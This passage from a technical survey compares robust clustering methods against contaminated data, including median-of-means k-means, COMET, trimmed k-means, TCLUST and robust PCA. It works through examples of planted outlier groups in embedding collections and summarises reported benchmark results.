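Brunet-Saumard and colleagues tested the method for choosing starting centres. They used three normal groups of 300 points in the plane, multiplied the coordinates of 27 points by 20, and compared the first partitions over 300 repetitions. Standard k-means++, which favours starting points far from those already chosen, had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.01, compared with 0.90 for the block version. When the 27 outliers formed one distant group instead, the scores were 0.51 and 0.89.

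Their theorem covers an idealised method that finds the centres with the smallest median block loss, which the algorithm only approximates. The theorem allows up to B/4 arbitrary outliers, and its bound on the excess loss does not contain d but has a large constant. For embeddings of length 1 and k = 100, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 5.9 billion, while a single centre at the mean already has a loss of at most 1. Paul, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Concentration Bounds toward a Unified Framework for Robust Clustering*, apply the median of block losses to a wider family of clustering objectives.

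COMET, which Chowdhury, Mandal and colleagues (2026) present in *Convex Clustering Redefined*, brings together block medians, fusion penalties and a capped loss. It minimises

medianⱼ [ (1/2b) Σ ‖xᵢ − uᵢ‖² over block j ] + (γ/2) Σ wᵢⱼ min(μ, ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²).

At each step, COMET divides the data into new blocks, and only the points in the median block pull their fitted points towards them. The cap μ switches off the attraction between fitted points more than √μ apart. At the end, COMET links nearby fitted points, treats each connected set as a cluster, and labels clusters smaller than half the average size as noise. The objective is no longer convex, so the method loses the guarantee of a unique best solution.

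To test it, Chowdhury and colleagues added points drawn uniformly from the smallest axis-aligned box containing each dataset. They scored only the original points. The table gives the average adjusted Rand index with 10% added noise.

| Data | k-means | Median-of-means k-means | Convex clustering | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
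| Wine | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Dermatology | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Lung | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Face images | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

COMET has the highest score in every row, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Where a method had no recommended settings, the researchers tuned it to maximise the adjusted Rand index, which requires the true labels. They also made both k-means methods estimate the number of clusters, and both found about 5 instead of 10 on the face images. Robust continuous clustering scored close to 0 on most of the datasets because it left almost every point in its own cluster. It did this on gene-expression data from 42 brain-tumour patients even without added noise, so the cause is probably poor settings rather than sensitivity to outliers.

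The brain data also suggest that the noise was mild. As it rose from 0% to 20%, COMET stayed at 0.65 and ordinary convex clustering fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. Each patient has 5,597 measurements, and uniform points in a box with that many dimensions are usually far from the data and from each other, so they form neither bridges nor a tight group that could pull a centre towards it. An attacker would choose points that form one or the other. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how to adapt the cost function to noise that follows a definite pattern.

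## Trimming outlying points

A capped loss requires the user to choose a distance beyond which points stop counting. Trimming requires a share α of the data to leave out, and the fit itself determines which points those are. Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán introduced this idea to clustering in 1997 under the name impartial trimming. Their method, trimmed k-means, chooses k centres and a set R of n − ⌊αn⌋ points to minimise

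Σᵢ∈R minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖².

The usual algorithm, which García-Escudero and colleagues describe, is Lloyd's with one extra step:

1. Pick k data points at random as starting centres.
2. Drop the αn points that lie furthest from their nearest centre.
3. Assign each remaining point to its nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the mean of its remaining points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the centres stop moving.

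One pass through steps 2 to 4 is called a concentration step. Each round starts from all the points, so a point dropped early can return later. As in Lloyd's algorithm, the objective never increases, because dropping the furthest points leaves the smallest sum for the current centres.

In the running example with 1% of the data at x = 20, ordinary k-means merges the two intervals. With α = 1%, trimmed k-means can discard the planted points and keep a centre for each interval, which gives an average squared distance of 0.08 from the remaining points to their nearest centre. If it instead gives the planted points a centre and trims the outer ends of the merged intervals, the average is 2.27. The best centres are therefore −1.5 and 1.5, as on clean data.

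### Why not delete the outliers first?

Deleting outliers once, before clustering, is simpler but can fail because the outliers can distort the distances used to find them. A common rule deletes points more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 10% of the running example's data lies at 20, the mean moves to 2 and the standard deviation rises to 6.2, so the planted points are only 2.9 standard deviations away and the rule keeps them. The rule would keep them even if they were further out, because the standard deviation grows with their distance. If 10% of the data lies at a single location, it can never be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

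Trimming by distance from fitted centres fails if the fit is already wrong. If 1% of the points are planted at x = 20, ordinary k-means puts a centre on them, so their distance to it is zero. The points furthest from their nearest centre are then genuine ones near −2 and 2.

Points between clusters are even harder to find in advance. García-Escudero and colleagues note that standard robust tools miss these bridge points because no single coordinate is unusual. A planted point at 0, for example, is close to the overall mean. Trimmed k-means removes it because it is 1.5 from either centre, while no genuine point is more than 0.5 from its nearest centre.

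### Clusters of different shapes

Trimmed k-means inherits from k-means a preference for round clusters of similar spread. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues (2008), in *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis*, introduced TCLUST to relax this. It fits a normal distribution to each cluster, with weight πⱼ, mean μⱼ and covariance matrix Σⱼ, and maximises

Σⱼ Σᵢ∈Rⱼ log[ πⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) ],

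where R₁, …, R_k are the clusters and the αn trimmed points belong to none of them. The concentration steps stay the same except that they rank points by the largest value of πⱼN(xᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) instead of by distance, and they update the weights and covariances as well as the means.

Without a further condition, this problem has no solution. Suppose one cluster's mean is a single data point and its standard deviation s shrinks toward zero. In one dimension, the log-density at that point is −log s plus a constant, which grows without limit, so a partition with this useless cluster eventually has a higher likelihood than any sensible partition. In d dimensions, the same thing happens when a cluster is fitted to a few points that lie almost on a line or a plane.

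TCLUST prevents clusters from collapsing by requiring that the largest eigenvalue of any cluster's covariance matrix be at most c times the smallest eigenvalue of any cluster's. These eigenvalues are the variances along each cluster's principal axes. If one cluster shrinks until its smallest variance is v, no variance in any cluster can exceed cv, so the other clusters have to shrink too and fit their members very badly. The penalty for this poor fit grows like 1/v, much faster than the gain from the collapsing cluster, which is of order log(1/v).

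If c = 1, all clusters must be round and have the same variance σ². With equal weights, the log-likelihood is then a constant minus

Σᵢ∈R minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖² / (2σ²),

plus a term that depends only on σ. Whatever σ is, the best centres and the best set R are those of trimmed k-means. If the weights are free, a point near a boundary tends to join the larger cluster, which counters the tendency of k-means to put the boundary too close to the larger group.

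The 2008 paper tested TCLUST on simulated data with 1,800 genuine points in three normal groups and 200 outliers scattered uniformly away from them. For round groups of equal spread and size in six dimensions, trimmed k-means misclassified 0.8% of points and TCLUST 0.9%. For groups of unequal size and very different spread, two of them overlapping, trimmed k-means misclassified 18.6% and TCLUST 3.9%. Both methods used α = 10%, the true share of outliers. *Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions* (Trapote, García-Escudero and Mayo-Iscar, 2026) reports that TCLUST is less reliable in practice with about eight or ten dimensions or more, because it becomes more sensitive to its starting values and has many more parameters to estimate.

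### Other distances

In the derivation of concentration steps, squared distance matters only because the mean minimises it. The same holds for every Bregman divergence, a measure of mismatch built from a strictly convex function φ:

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y)·(x − y).

With φ(x) = ‖x‖², the Bregman divergence is the squared Euclidean distance. In *Robust Bregman Clustering*, Brécheteau, Fischer and Levrard (2020) trim with any Bregman divergence by substituting it for the distance in steps 2 and 3. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

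The divergence determines which points are treated as outlying. For counts, a natural choice is x log(x/y) − (x − y), which corresponds to the Poisson distribution. A count of 20 in a cluster with mean 10 has a divergence of 3.9, and a count of 110 in a cluster with mean 100 has a divergence of 0.5, although the squared distance is 100 in both cases. Squared distance would therefore trim too many members of clusters with high counts.

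Brécheteau and colleagues applied this method to 189 passages by four novelists, describing each passage by how often it used 50 common words. They added 20 outliers, 15 from the King James Bible and 5 from speeches by Barack Obama. With four clusters, the Poisson version scored 0.73 on normalised mutual information, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical partitions, compared with 0.53 for trimmed k-means and 0.49 for TCLUST. Word counts are hand-built vectors, so these results do not show which divergence would suit learned embeddings.

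### Modelling the outliers instead

Trimming can be justified in terms of likelihood. In Gallegos and Ritter's spurious-outliers model, the genuine points come from k normal distributions, and each outlier may come from its own distribution. If every outlier's distribution can be placed anywhere, each discarded point contributes the same constant to the likelihood. Maximising the likelihood then means finding the points that k normal distributions fit best and trimming the rest.

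Other methods describe the outliers explicitly. One common approach adds a uniform component to a Gaussian mixture, so that the density becomes

p₀/V + Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

where V is the volume of a region containing all the data and p₀ is the estimated share of noise. This has the advantage of estimating the noise share rather than requiring α. Another approach replaces each normal distribution by a heavy-tailed t-distribution. Outliers then still belong to a cluster, even if they lie far from all of them, and the user has to decide how much of each tail to disregard.

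A single point can make both methods break down, but only if it is extremely far away, because V grows with the outlier's distance and the log-likelihood falls only with the logarithm of V. In the running example, fitting both intervals with one normal distribution instead of two lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.97 per genuine point. With 100 genuine points, an outlier would have to be around 10⁴² away before a uniform component gave worse results than merging the intervals. Hennig's RIMLE method removes this weakness by replacing p₀/V with p₀ times a fixed constant. A distant point then has a limited effect, as with a capped loss, but the user has to choose the constant.

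### Trimming too little or too much

If the trimmed share α is smaller than the contaminated share ε, some outliers must stay in the fit. With α = 0.5% and ε = 1% in the running example, half the planted points remain. The two intervals merge once the planted points lie beyond about 22.6, compared with 16.6 for ordinary k-means. With the planted points at x = 20, the intervals stay separate, but the remaining outliers pull the right-hand centre from 1.5 to about 1.69.

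Moderate overtrimming does much less harm than undertrimming. With α = 5% and ε = 1%, trimmed k-means discards the planted points and then the points at both ends of each interval. The centres stay at −1.5 and 1.5, although the clusters look slightly tighter than they are. Gallegos and Ritter likewise found that their estimates depended little on how many points they kept, unless they kept too many.

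Setting the trimming fraction α high can remove a small genuine group. *Group recovery after trimming, and level-free flagging, in robust clusterwise regression* (2026) reports simulations in which a trimming method discarded a group of 20% of the data even when there were no outliers. The groups in that study lie along lines rather than around centres, but the mechanism is the same. One remedy is to trim heavily first and then reinstate the points that fit the resulting clusters well. This recovers genuine points at the edges of clusters, but not a cluster that no longer has a fitted centre.

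### A tight planted group

Planted points are dangerous when they fit better than genuine ones. Brécheteau and colleagues give an example with two clusters, one with all its points at −1 and the other with all its points at 1. Suppose the smaller cluster holds 10% of the data and the method trims a fraction α = 9.5%. Adding 5% noise at a single distant position reduces the smaller cluster's share to 9.5%, so the method can discard that entire cluster and move its centre to the noise, with zero clustering loss. The noise is then kept even though it makes up less of the data than the method can trim.

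In that example α is nearly as large as the smaller cluster. When clusters are diffuse, problems start at much lower values of α. The table uses the earlier setup of 10,000 embeddings in 100 clusters, with one pair of clusters at a cosine of 0.8 and a tight planted group orthogonal to all of them. For the same tight and diffuse clusters as before, it shows how many planted vectors it takes before trimmed k-means does better by keeping the planted group and merging what is left of the pair.

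| Points trimmed | Tight clusters | Diffuse clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary k-means) | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 21 | 13 |
| 20 | 30 | 18 |
| 50 | 58 | 13 |
| 80 | 84 | 7 |

For tight clusters, more trimming gives more protection. For diffuse clusters, protection peaks at about 20 trimmed points and then declines, and at 80 the method does worse than ordinary k-means. Discarding a member of a diffuse cluster lowers the clustering objective by the point's squared distance from the centre, about 0.51, while discarding a planted vector from its own tight cluster does not lower it. When the method may discard more points, it can remove more of one real cluster, and merging the remainder with its neighbour then raises the objective less.

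These figures again compare only objective values and treat all members of a diffuse cluster as equally far from its centre. They still suggest that keeping α below the size of the smallest cluster, as García-Escudero and colleagues advise, is not a sufficient safeguard. TCLUST can make the problem worse because its objective gives tight clusters a higher density. The log density at the centre of the tightest permitted cluster can exceed that at the centre of the widest by up to (d/2) log c, which is 11.7 for d = 6 and c = 50.

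### Bad starting points

The centres that minimise the objective may also be hard to find. Suppose the algorithm starts with one centre at 1 and the other on the planted points at 20, with α = 1%. The planted points are at distance zero from their centre, so they stay in the fit, and the algorithm trims a small part of the left-hand interval instead. It stops with centres at about 0.02 and 20. More concentration steps do not help, so users run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the best objective value.

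Random starts work well in this example, since only 2% of them include a planted point. They work less well with more clusters. For ten clusters of equal size, ten randomly chosen points include one from each cluster in only 0.04% of draws. The concentration steps can repair some of the other starts, but a small cluster with no centre nearby may be trimmed before any centre reaches it, because its points fit worst.

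Brécheteau and colleagues suggest k-means++ as a possible improvement. It picks each new centre with probability proportional to the squared distance from the centres already chosen, so it is also more likely to pick outliers. If the first centre in the running example is at 1.5, k-means++ puts the second on the planted points with a probability of 43%, compared with 1% for a uniform choice. Several restarts would still be necessary.

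### Choosing α and k together

The right α depends on k and the bound c. A distant group may be contamination for one k and a cluster for another. The 2008 paper on TCLUST shows this with three normal groups, the most scattered of which holds 10% of the data. TCLUST discards the scattered group with k = 2, α = 10% and c = 5, but finds all three groups with k = 3, α = 0 and c = 50.

Trimmed likelihood curves show how the number of clusters k and the trimming level α interact. Each curve plots the highest log-likelihood that TCLUST reaches for one k against α. If the curve for k + 1 is well above the curve for k at some α, an additional cluster is worthwhile at that trimming level. If the curves nearly coincide, k clusters are enough. The curves can coincide because TCLUST can give an unnecessary cluster a weight of zero, whereas in k-means an extra centre nearly always lowers the objective,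 even if the data contain no further cluster.

*Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering* (García-Escudero, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) replaces visual inspection of the curves with a test. For a given k and α, the test simulates datasets from the fitted clusters, leaves the trimmed points where they are, and records how much the likelihood improves with one more cluster. If more than 10% of the simulated improvements exceed the real one, chance can explain the real improvement, and k is acceptable. The procedure starts with α = 0, finds the smallest acceptable k, and then raises α in steps, recording a new pair of k and α only when a smaller k becomes acceptable.

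The first example has 900 points in four normal clusters and 100 spread over two rectangles, 20 in one and 80 in the other. The test accepts three solutions: six clusters without trimming, five with 7.5% trimmed, and four with 10% trimmed. With 100 simulated datasets per test, the procedure took about 7,400 TCLUST fits for 1,000 points in two dimensions, so it would require a great deal of computation for a large collection of embeddings.

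In simulations with two or six dimensions, the test found the true number of clusters more often than its competitors when the data contained a few uniformly scattered outliers. For this comparison, García-Escudero and colleagues always chose the accepted solution with the least trimming, but they stress that this is only a convention and that another accepted solution may suit the user better.

Real data often support more than one choice. For 271 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, the test gives two solutions, which differ in whether they treat six unusual eruptions as a cluster or as anomalies. *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (2026) applied the curves to data from the same geyser. The curves clearly indicated two clusters but had no clear bend to indicate α, because the likelihood improved almost linearly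 with more trimming. For the novelists' passages, Brécheteau and colleagues looked for sudden changes of slope in similar curves and found three reasonable answers: six sources with no trimming, the four novelists with about 10% trimmed, or three novelists with about 16% trimmed and Mark Twain's passages among the outliers.

Recent work continues to automate the choice of the trimming proportion α. *Regularized trimmed Factorial and Reduced K-means for contaminated high-dimensional data* (2026) cites a new method for selecting α jointly with the number of clusters, and notes that α changes both the groups and the points that represent them. Automatic selection can rule out values that fit the data badly, but it can't rule out a cluster made of planted points, because giving a tight planted group its own cluster improves the likelihood.

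## Robust clustering in high dimensions

Most simulations that support trimming use two to six dimensions, whereas embeddings have hundreds or thousands. In high dimensions, a single distance carries less information and a random start rarely succeeds. A method that models the shape of each cluster also has far more parameters to estimate.

### Distances between noisy points

Suppose each cluster follows a normal distribution in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The squared distance between two members of one cluster then has mean 2d and standard deviation 2√(2d), so its relative spread is √(2/d), which is 100% for d = 2 but only 5% for d = 768. In 768 dimensions, the mean is 1,536 and the standard deviation is 78. If the centres of two clusters are 5 apart, the mean squared distance between points from different clusters is 1,561. This is only 25 more than the mean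 within a cluster, about a third of the standard deviation, so a single distance is weak evidence about whether two points belong together.

The clusters still exist, but their centres are hard to find. If both centres were known, assigning each point to the nearer one would misplace only 0.6% of points for any d, because only the noise along the line between the centres affects the assignment.

The concentration of distances in high dimensions makes some contamination easier to find and some harder. In a Gaussian cluster with unit variance in every direction, nearly all members lie close to √d from the centre, which is about 28 for d = 768. Noise scattered over a larger region stands out because its distances concentrate around a larger value. But an attacker can plant a point at distance 28 along a single direction, and trimming by distance cannot separate it from genuine members, even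 though they rarely go beyond 3 in that direction.

### When Lloyd's algorithm stays where it starts

*The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) proves that Lloyd's algorithm can fail even when the clusters are easy to separate. In its model, two cluster centres have random coordinates with variance 1, and each point is its cluster's centre plus normal noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. If σ² exceeds the number of points n, and the dimension d is large enough, on the order of n³, then with high probability almost every partition is a fixed point. The only exceptions are very unbalanced partitions. From any other starting partition, Lloyd's algorithm stops at once and returns that partition unchanged.

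The failure arises because each centre is an average that includes the very point whose distance the algorithm measures. Take two clusters of c points each, correct except for one misplaced point. Per coordinate, its expected squared distance is

2(1 − 1/c)² + (1 − 1/c)σ² to the wrong centre, and
(1 + 1/c)σ² to the right one.

The first term is the true distance between the clusters. The rest is noise, which is smaller for the wrong centre because the point has pulled that centre slightly towards itself. For c = 50 and σ² = 60, the two values are 60.72 and 61.20, so the point is on average closer to the wrong centre. With d = 3,072, the true centres are about ten standard deviations apart, yet under a normal approximation, Lloyd's algorithm has only a 20% chance of moving the point back.

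Hartigan's 1975 algorithm minimises the same objective but moves one point at a time. It multiplies the squared distance to the point's own centre by c/(c − 1) and the squared distance to the other centre by c/(c + 1), so the difference between them is the exact change in the objective. These factors turn both noise terms into σ². The values become 61.96 and 60.00, and the chance of a correct move rises above 99.9%. Lederman and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Hartigan's algorithm has no incorrect fixed point once d is large enough, on the order of nσ⁴. They therefore reject the common explanation that clustering fails in high dimension because all distances are nearly equal.

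*An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2025) showed that any single typical partition is probably a fixed point of Lloyd's algorithm when the dimension d is large. The 2026 theorem covers nearly all partitions at once, which requires a much higher dimension. For n = 100, its bound becomes informative only at about three million dimensions, ignoring a constant factor. Lederman and colleagues call their bounds conservative, and in their simulations the algorithm performed poorly even far outside the range that the theorem covers.

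Large clusters of embeddings are probably safe from this effect. The earlier example had two diffuse clusters on the unit sphere, whose centres had length 0.7 and a cosine of 0.8 between them. The same comparison of expected distances shows that a misplaced point would get stuck there only if the clusters had fewer than eight members. In clusters of 85, the average at the lowest level of the DINOv3 curation, a point would get stuck only if the centres were within about 0.11 of each other.

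The tests on real data used newsgroup posts with 5,000 features each and face photographs with 4,096 pixels each. Taking the best result from 500 starts, Hartigan's algorithm had higher normalised mutual information than Lloyd's, with 0.54 against 0.27 for 200 posts on two topics, 0.31 against 0.23 for 1,000 posts on ten topics, and 0.77 against 0.74 for 400 photographs of 40 people. None of these datasets contained added contamination. Hartigan's algorithm searches for the k-means solution more effectively, but that solution still merges clusters when a planted group is large or distant enough.

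### Covariance matrices and random starts

TCLUST, the trimming method of García-Escudero and colleagues, fits a full covariance matrix to each cluster. In d dimensions, each matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which is 21 for d = 6 and 295,296 for d = 768. At d = 768, a hundred clusters would need almost 30 million. Setting the eigenvalue bound c close to 1 stabilises the estimates but makes the method more like trimmed k-means.

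Starting values are a second obstacle. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer than d + 1 points is singular, so TCLUST begins by drawing k(d + 1) points at random. Trapote and colleagues explain that, ideally, these points include no outliers and each batch of d + 1 comes from a single cluster. With two clusters in 200 dimensions and 5% contamination, the chance that none of the 402 points is an outlier is about one in a billion. TCLUST can recover from an imperfect start, but these odds may explain why more restarts help so little.

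### Clusters near low-dimensional subspaces

If the members of a cluster vary mainly along a few directions, a method can estimate those directions and use a simple model for the rest. Robust linear grouping (2009) gives each cluster a flat subspace Bⱼ, such as a line or a plane, and discards a share α of the points. It minimises the sum of squared distances from the retained points to their nearest subspace. If every subspace is a single point, this is trimmed k-means.

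Robust linear grouping ignores where a point lies along its cluster's subspace. If one cluster lies along the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, a planted point at (1,000, 0) has distance zero from the fitted line, so the method will not trim it. For the same reason, when two subspaces cross, one cluster can absorb members of the other that lie far from its own points.

Trapote and colleagues combine this approach with TCLUST in a method called trimmed HDDC, after an earlier method, High-Dimensional Data Clustering. Cluster j has qⱼ main directions, each with its own variance λⱼₗ, and a single variance λⱼ for the remaining d − qⱼ directions. Write tₗ for the position of x along main direction l, measured from the cluster's mean, and r for the part of x − μⱼ outside the main directions. The log-density that decides both assignment and trimming is then

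log πⱼ − ½ [ Σₗ tₗ²/λⱼₗ + ‖r‖²/λⱼ + Σₗ log λⱼₗ + (d − qⱼ) log λⱼ + d log 2π ].

The planted point at (1,000, 0) now has a very large t₁²/λⱼ₁ and a low density. With ten main directions in 768 dimensions, the covariance has about 7,600 parameters instead of 295,296.

Two bounds replace TCLUST's single eigenvalue bound. Across all clusters, the largest main variance may be at most c₁ times the smallest main variance, and the largest remaining variance λⱼ may be at most c₂ times the smallest remaining variance. The user may set c₁ to infinity, but c₂ must be finite. Otherwise clusters can collapse, as they can in TCLUST without its eigenvalue bound.

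The algorithm uses concentration steps, as TCLUST does, and re-estimates each qⱼ during them from large drops between successive eigenvalues. Adding main directions always improves the fit, so the algorithm penalizes the number of parameters when choosing among the final solutions. Initializing cluster j requires only qⱼ + 2 points.

In the simulations, 570 points came from one normal cluster in 200 dimensions, 380 from another, and 50 from a uniform distribution on the box [−2, 2]²⁰⁰. All methods received the true k = 2 and α = 5%. Three scenarios varied the number of main directions and whether the clusters shared them. Trimmed HDDC was almost perfectly accurate in all three, even when the cluster means coincided. Robust linear grouping did well when the clusters had many main directions and did not share them, but its average accuracy fell below 0.9 when they did. TCLUST generally stayed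 at or below 0.6, even with a looser eigenvalue bound, while putting every point in the larger cluster would score 0.57.

Trimmed HDDC can also fail if the user sets the initial number of main directions too high. Starting from 15 reduced its accuracy to between 0.60 and 0.65 in two scenarios. With that setting, each start draws 17 points per cluster, and the chance that each batch comes entirely from a different cluster, with no outliers, is about one in a hundred billion. Starting from 1 requires only three points per cluster and raises the chance to 2%, or about five of the 250 starts used. Starting from 5 also worked well, although the chance was only about one in 22,000, so a perfect start is not essential.

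This comparison suits trimmed HDDC because the clusters have exactly the covariance structure it assumes. The noise was also fairly easy to identify. In the first scenario, noise points had an average squared distance of 267 from the origin, while points in the first and second clusters averaged 54 and 95 from their own cluster means. The simulations did not include a tight group of planted points.

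Trapote and colleagues tested the methods on 1,756 real images of handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, each with 256 pixel values. They added 195 images of other digits and 45 artificial images, such as stripes and checkerboards, so outliers made up 12% of the collection. Both trimming methods discarded 20% of the images. Each trimming method's error rate covers every image it kept, including any remaining outliers.

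| Method | Error | Outliers discarded | Genuine images discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed HDDC | 7% | 240 of 240 | 159 |
| TCLUST | over 38% | 225 of 240 | 174 |
| HDDC without trimming | over 39% | none | none |

Without trimming, most of the added digits formed their own cluster and the 3s and 5s merged, as the two intervals do in the running example. TCLUST removed nearly all the outliers but still mixed 3s and 5s in two of its clusters, so its difficulty was probably the high dimension rather than the contamination. These results come from one typical run on pixels, not learned embeddings. With learned embeddings, the encoder may already have removed much of the handwriting variation that the main directions had to describe here.

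### Reducing the dimension first

A simpler response is to reduce the dimension with principal component analysis (PCA) and then cluster. PCA keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Lederman and colleagues found that applying PCA first substantially improved Lloyd's algorithm on clean simulated data.

The directions of greatest variance may not be the ones that separate the clusters. Suppose two groups of equal size have means of −2 and 2 in one coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a second coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10. The overall variances are 4.25 and 100, so keeping only the direction of greatest variance keeps the second coordinate and loses the clusters.

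Contamination can also determine which directions PCA keeps. For the two tight clusters of embeddings at a cosine of 0.8, the variance along the line between them is 0.1(1 − ε). A tight planted group orthogonal to both clusters adds a variance of 1.9ε(1 − ε) along the line from their midpoint to the group. This becomes the leading direction when ε exceeds about 5.3%, the same share at which 2-means merges the clusters in the full space. PCA to one dimension therefore gives no protection in this example.

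Robust versions of PCA limit this effect. Spatial-sign PCA scales each point's deviation from a robust centre to length 1 before finding the main directions, so a distant point has no more influence than a near one. In the same example, with the spatial median as the centre, the planted group would have to make up a third of the data to determine the leading direction.

### Estimating clusters and directions together

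Joint methods choose the directions and the clusters in the same fit. Factorial k-means looks for a subspace in which the groups are compact. Reduced k-means also requires the subspace to lose little of the data, so it adds the squared length of everything the projection discards to the factorial k-means objective.

Di Nuzzo and Farnè, in *Regularized trimmed Factorial and Reduced K-means for contaminated high-dimensional data*, developed trimmed versions of both methods that still work when d exceeds the number of retained points. Their algorithm alternates between choosing directions, assigning points to projected centres and trimming the points with the largest residuals. The factorial version selects directions with low within-group variance, and the reduced version selects those with high between-group variance. Adding a small constant to the scatter matrices keeps the calculation well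 defined.

The simulations covered 41 designs with 30 datasets each. Every dataset had 120 points in 60, 120 or 240 dimensions. In the contaminated designs, 12 points either formed bridges between clusters or received large random errors in every coordinate. The next table shows each method's average adjusted Rand index on the genuine points when it is given the true number of clusters, subspace dimension and trimming level.

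| Method | Clean | Bridges | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed k-means, all variables | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Classical PCA, then trimmed k-means | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Spatial-sign PCA, then trimmed k-means | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ROBPCA (another robust PCA), then trimmed k-means | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trimmed factorial k-means | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Trimmed reduced k-means | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

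Trimming after classical PCA came too late, because the outliers had already determined the principal directions. Robust PCA followed by trimmed k-means did better than the joint methods and took less than a second per fit, while the joint methods took about six seconds.

The benchmark does not test the main reason for using joint methods. In these designs, the directions that separate the clusters also have the greatest variance, which is why classical PCA worked perfectly on clean data. In the two-coordinate PCA example, robust PCA would also keep the wrong coordinate. The large errors pointed in random directions, so the table does not show how well robust PCA would work against coordinated errors.

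A low adjusted Rand index can have three causes, which Di Nuzzo and Farnè measured separately:

- The data contain no signal, meaning that no low-dimensional projection supports the true grouping.
- The search never reaches a good solution.
- The search reaches a good solution, but the selection rule prefers another.

They examined these causes in five designs with large errors and more closely spaced clusters. A projection computed with the true labels classified every genuine point correctly in every dataset, so the first cause never applied. The table shows the percentage of datasets in which at least one of 100 starts reached an adjusted Rand index of at least 0.90, and the percentage in which the method also selected such a solution.

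| Dimensions | Noise variance outside the subspace | Factorial: reached | Factorial: selected | Reduced: reached | Reduced: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| 120 | 2 | 40 | 33 | 37 | 13 |
| 240 | 0.25 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 90 |
| 240 | 1 | 93 | 80 | 97 | 43 |
| 240 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, more starts of the same kind would probably not have helped. In the second-to-last row, reduced k-means almost always found a good solution but selected it less than half the time, so a better selection rule would help more. A user without labels cannot distinguish these cases using only the final clustering.

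Like Lloyd's algorithm, the search can get stuck at its starting partition. When d exceeds the number of retained points, any partition, right or wrong, has directions along which the points in each group nearly coincide, and choosing those directions tends to confirm the starting partition. Good starts are therefore especially important, and Di Nuzzo and Farnè suggest adding the results of robust PCA to them.

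When factorial k-means and reduced k-means also had to choose the number of clusters, the dimension of the subspace and the trimming level, both detected the large errors in all 510 affected datasets and trimmed exactly 10%, because points with errors in every coordinate lie much further out than the rest. But factorial k-means found the correct number of clusters and dimensions in only 66% of these datasets, and reduced k-means in 53%.

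### Spatial medians and uninformative variables

Another approach keeps the original variables but drops those that do not help to separate the clusters. Zhao, Zhuang and Feng (2026), in *Sparse K-spatial-median clustering for high-dimensional data*, combine this with spatial medians, the centres used in the Euclidean version of k-medians. At a spatial median m that does not coincide with a data point, the unit vectors pointing to the members of the group cancel:

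Σ (xᵢ − m)/‖xᵢ − m‖ = 0.

Each point therefore affects the centre through its direction, not its distance. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes this as the essential gain in robustness over k-means.

After updating the centres, the method scores each variable by summing, over clusters, the absolute difference between the cluster's centre and the average centre. With three centres at 0, 0 and 3 in some variable, the average is 1 and the score is 4. The method ignores variables with scores below a threshold when it next assigns points to clusters, but still uses them to compute the medians. To choose the threshold, Zhao and colleagues shuffle each variable independently across the points, which destroys the clusters but preserves each variable's distribution. They select the threshold at which the centres are most clearly further apart in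 the real data than in the shuffled data.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, with a suitable fixed threshold, their method recovers the true clusters and the informative variables as the number of points grows. The theorem allows heavy tails but requires the cluster centres to be more than four times as far apart as the largest likely distance from a point to its own centre. For normal clusters with standard deviation 1 in 768 dimensions, this means a separation of more than 110, although a separation of 5 is enough to classify over 99% of points correctly from known centres. The theorem also assumes that every point belongs to a true cluster, so it does not cover planted groups. They report competitive accuracy and better stability than k-means and sparse k-means in simulations, including one in which 10% of the points had three times the usual spread.

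The method has two weaknesses on embeddings that may contain poisoned data. Its loss still grows without limit, so a planted group can capture a centre, as with any form of k-medians. The captured centre then raises the scores of the variables in which the planted group differs from the rest. Like the coordinate version of k-medians, the method also depends on the choice of axes, because it drops individual variables. Rotating the embeddings preserves every Euclidean distance but can spread the information from a few variables over all of them.

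### Clustering directions

Embeddings of length 1 can be clustered with centres that are also unit vectors, a method called spherical k-means. The best centre for a group is then its mean scaled to length 1. The trimmed version repeatedly drops the αn points with the lowest cosine similarity to their nearest centre, reassigns the others, and updates the centres. As in trimmed k-means, no step can raise the objective.

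Clustering embeddings by direction offers little extra protection against a tight planted group. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 embeddings in 100 equal clusters, where one pair of clusters has a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the planted vectors are orthogonal to every cluster. It shows how many planted vectors it takes, without trimming, for merging the pair to give a lower clustering loss than keeping it separate.

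| Method | Tight clusters | Diffuse clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary k-means | 12 | 8 |
| Spherical k-means | 11 | 8 |

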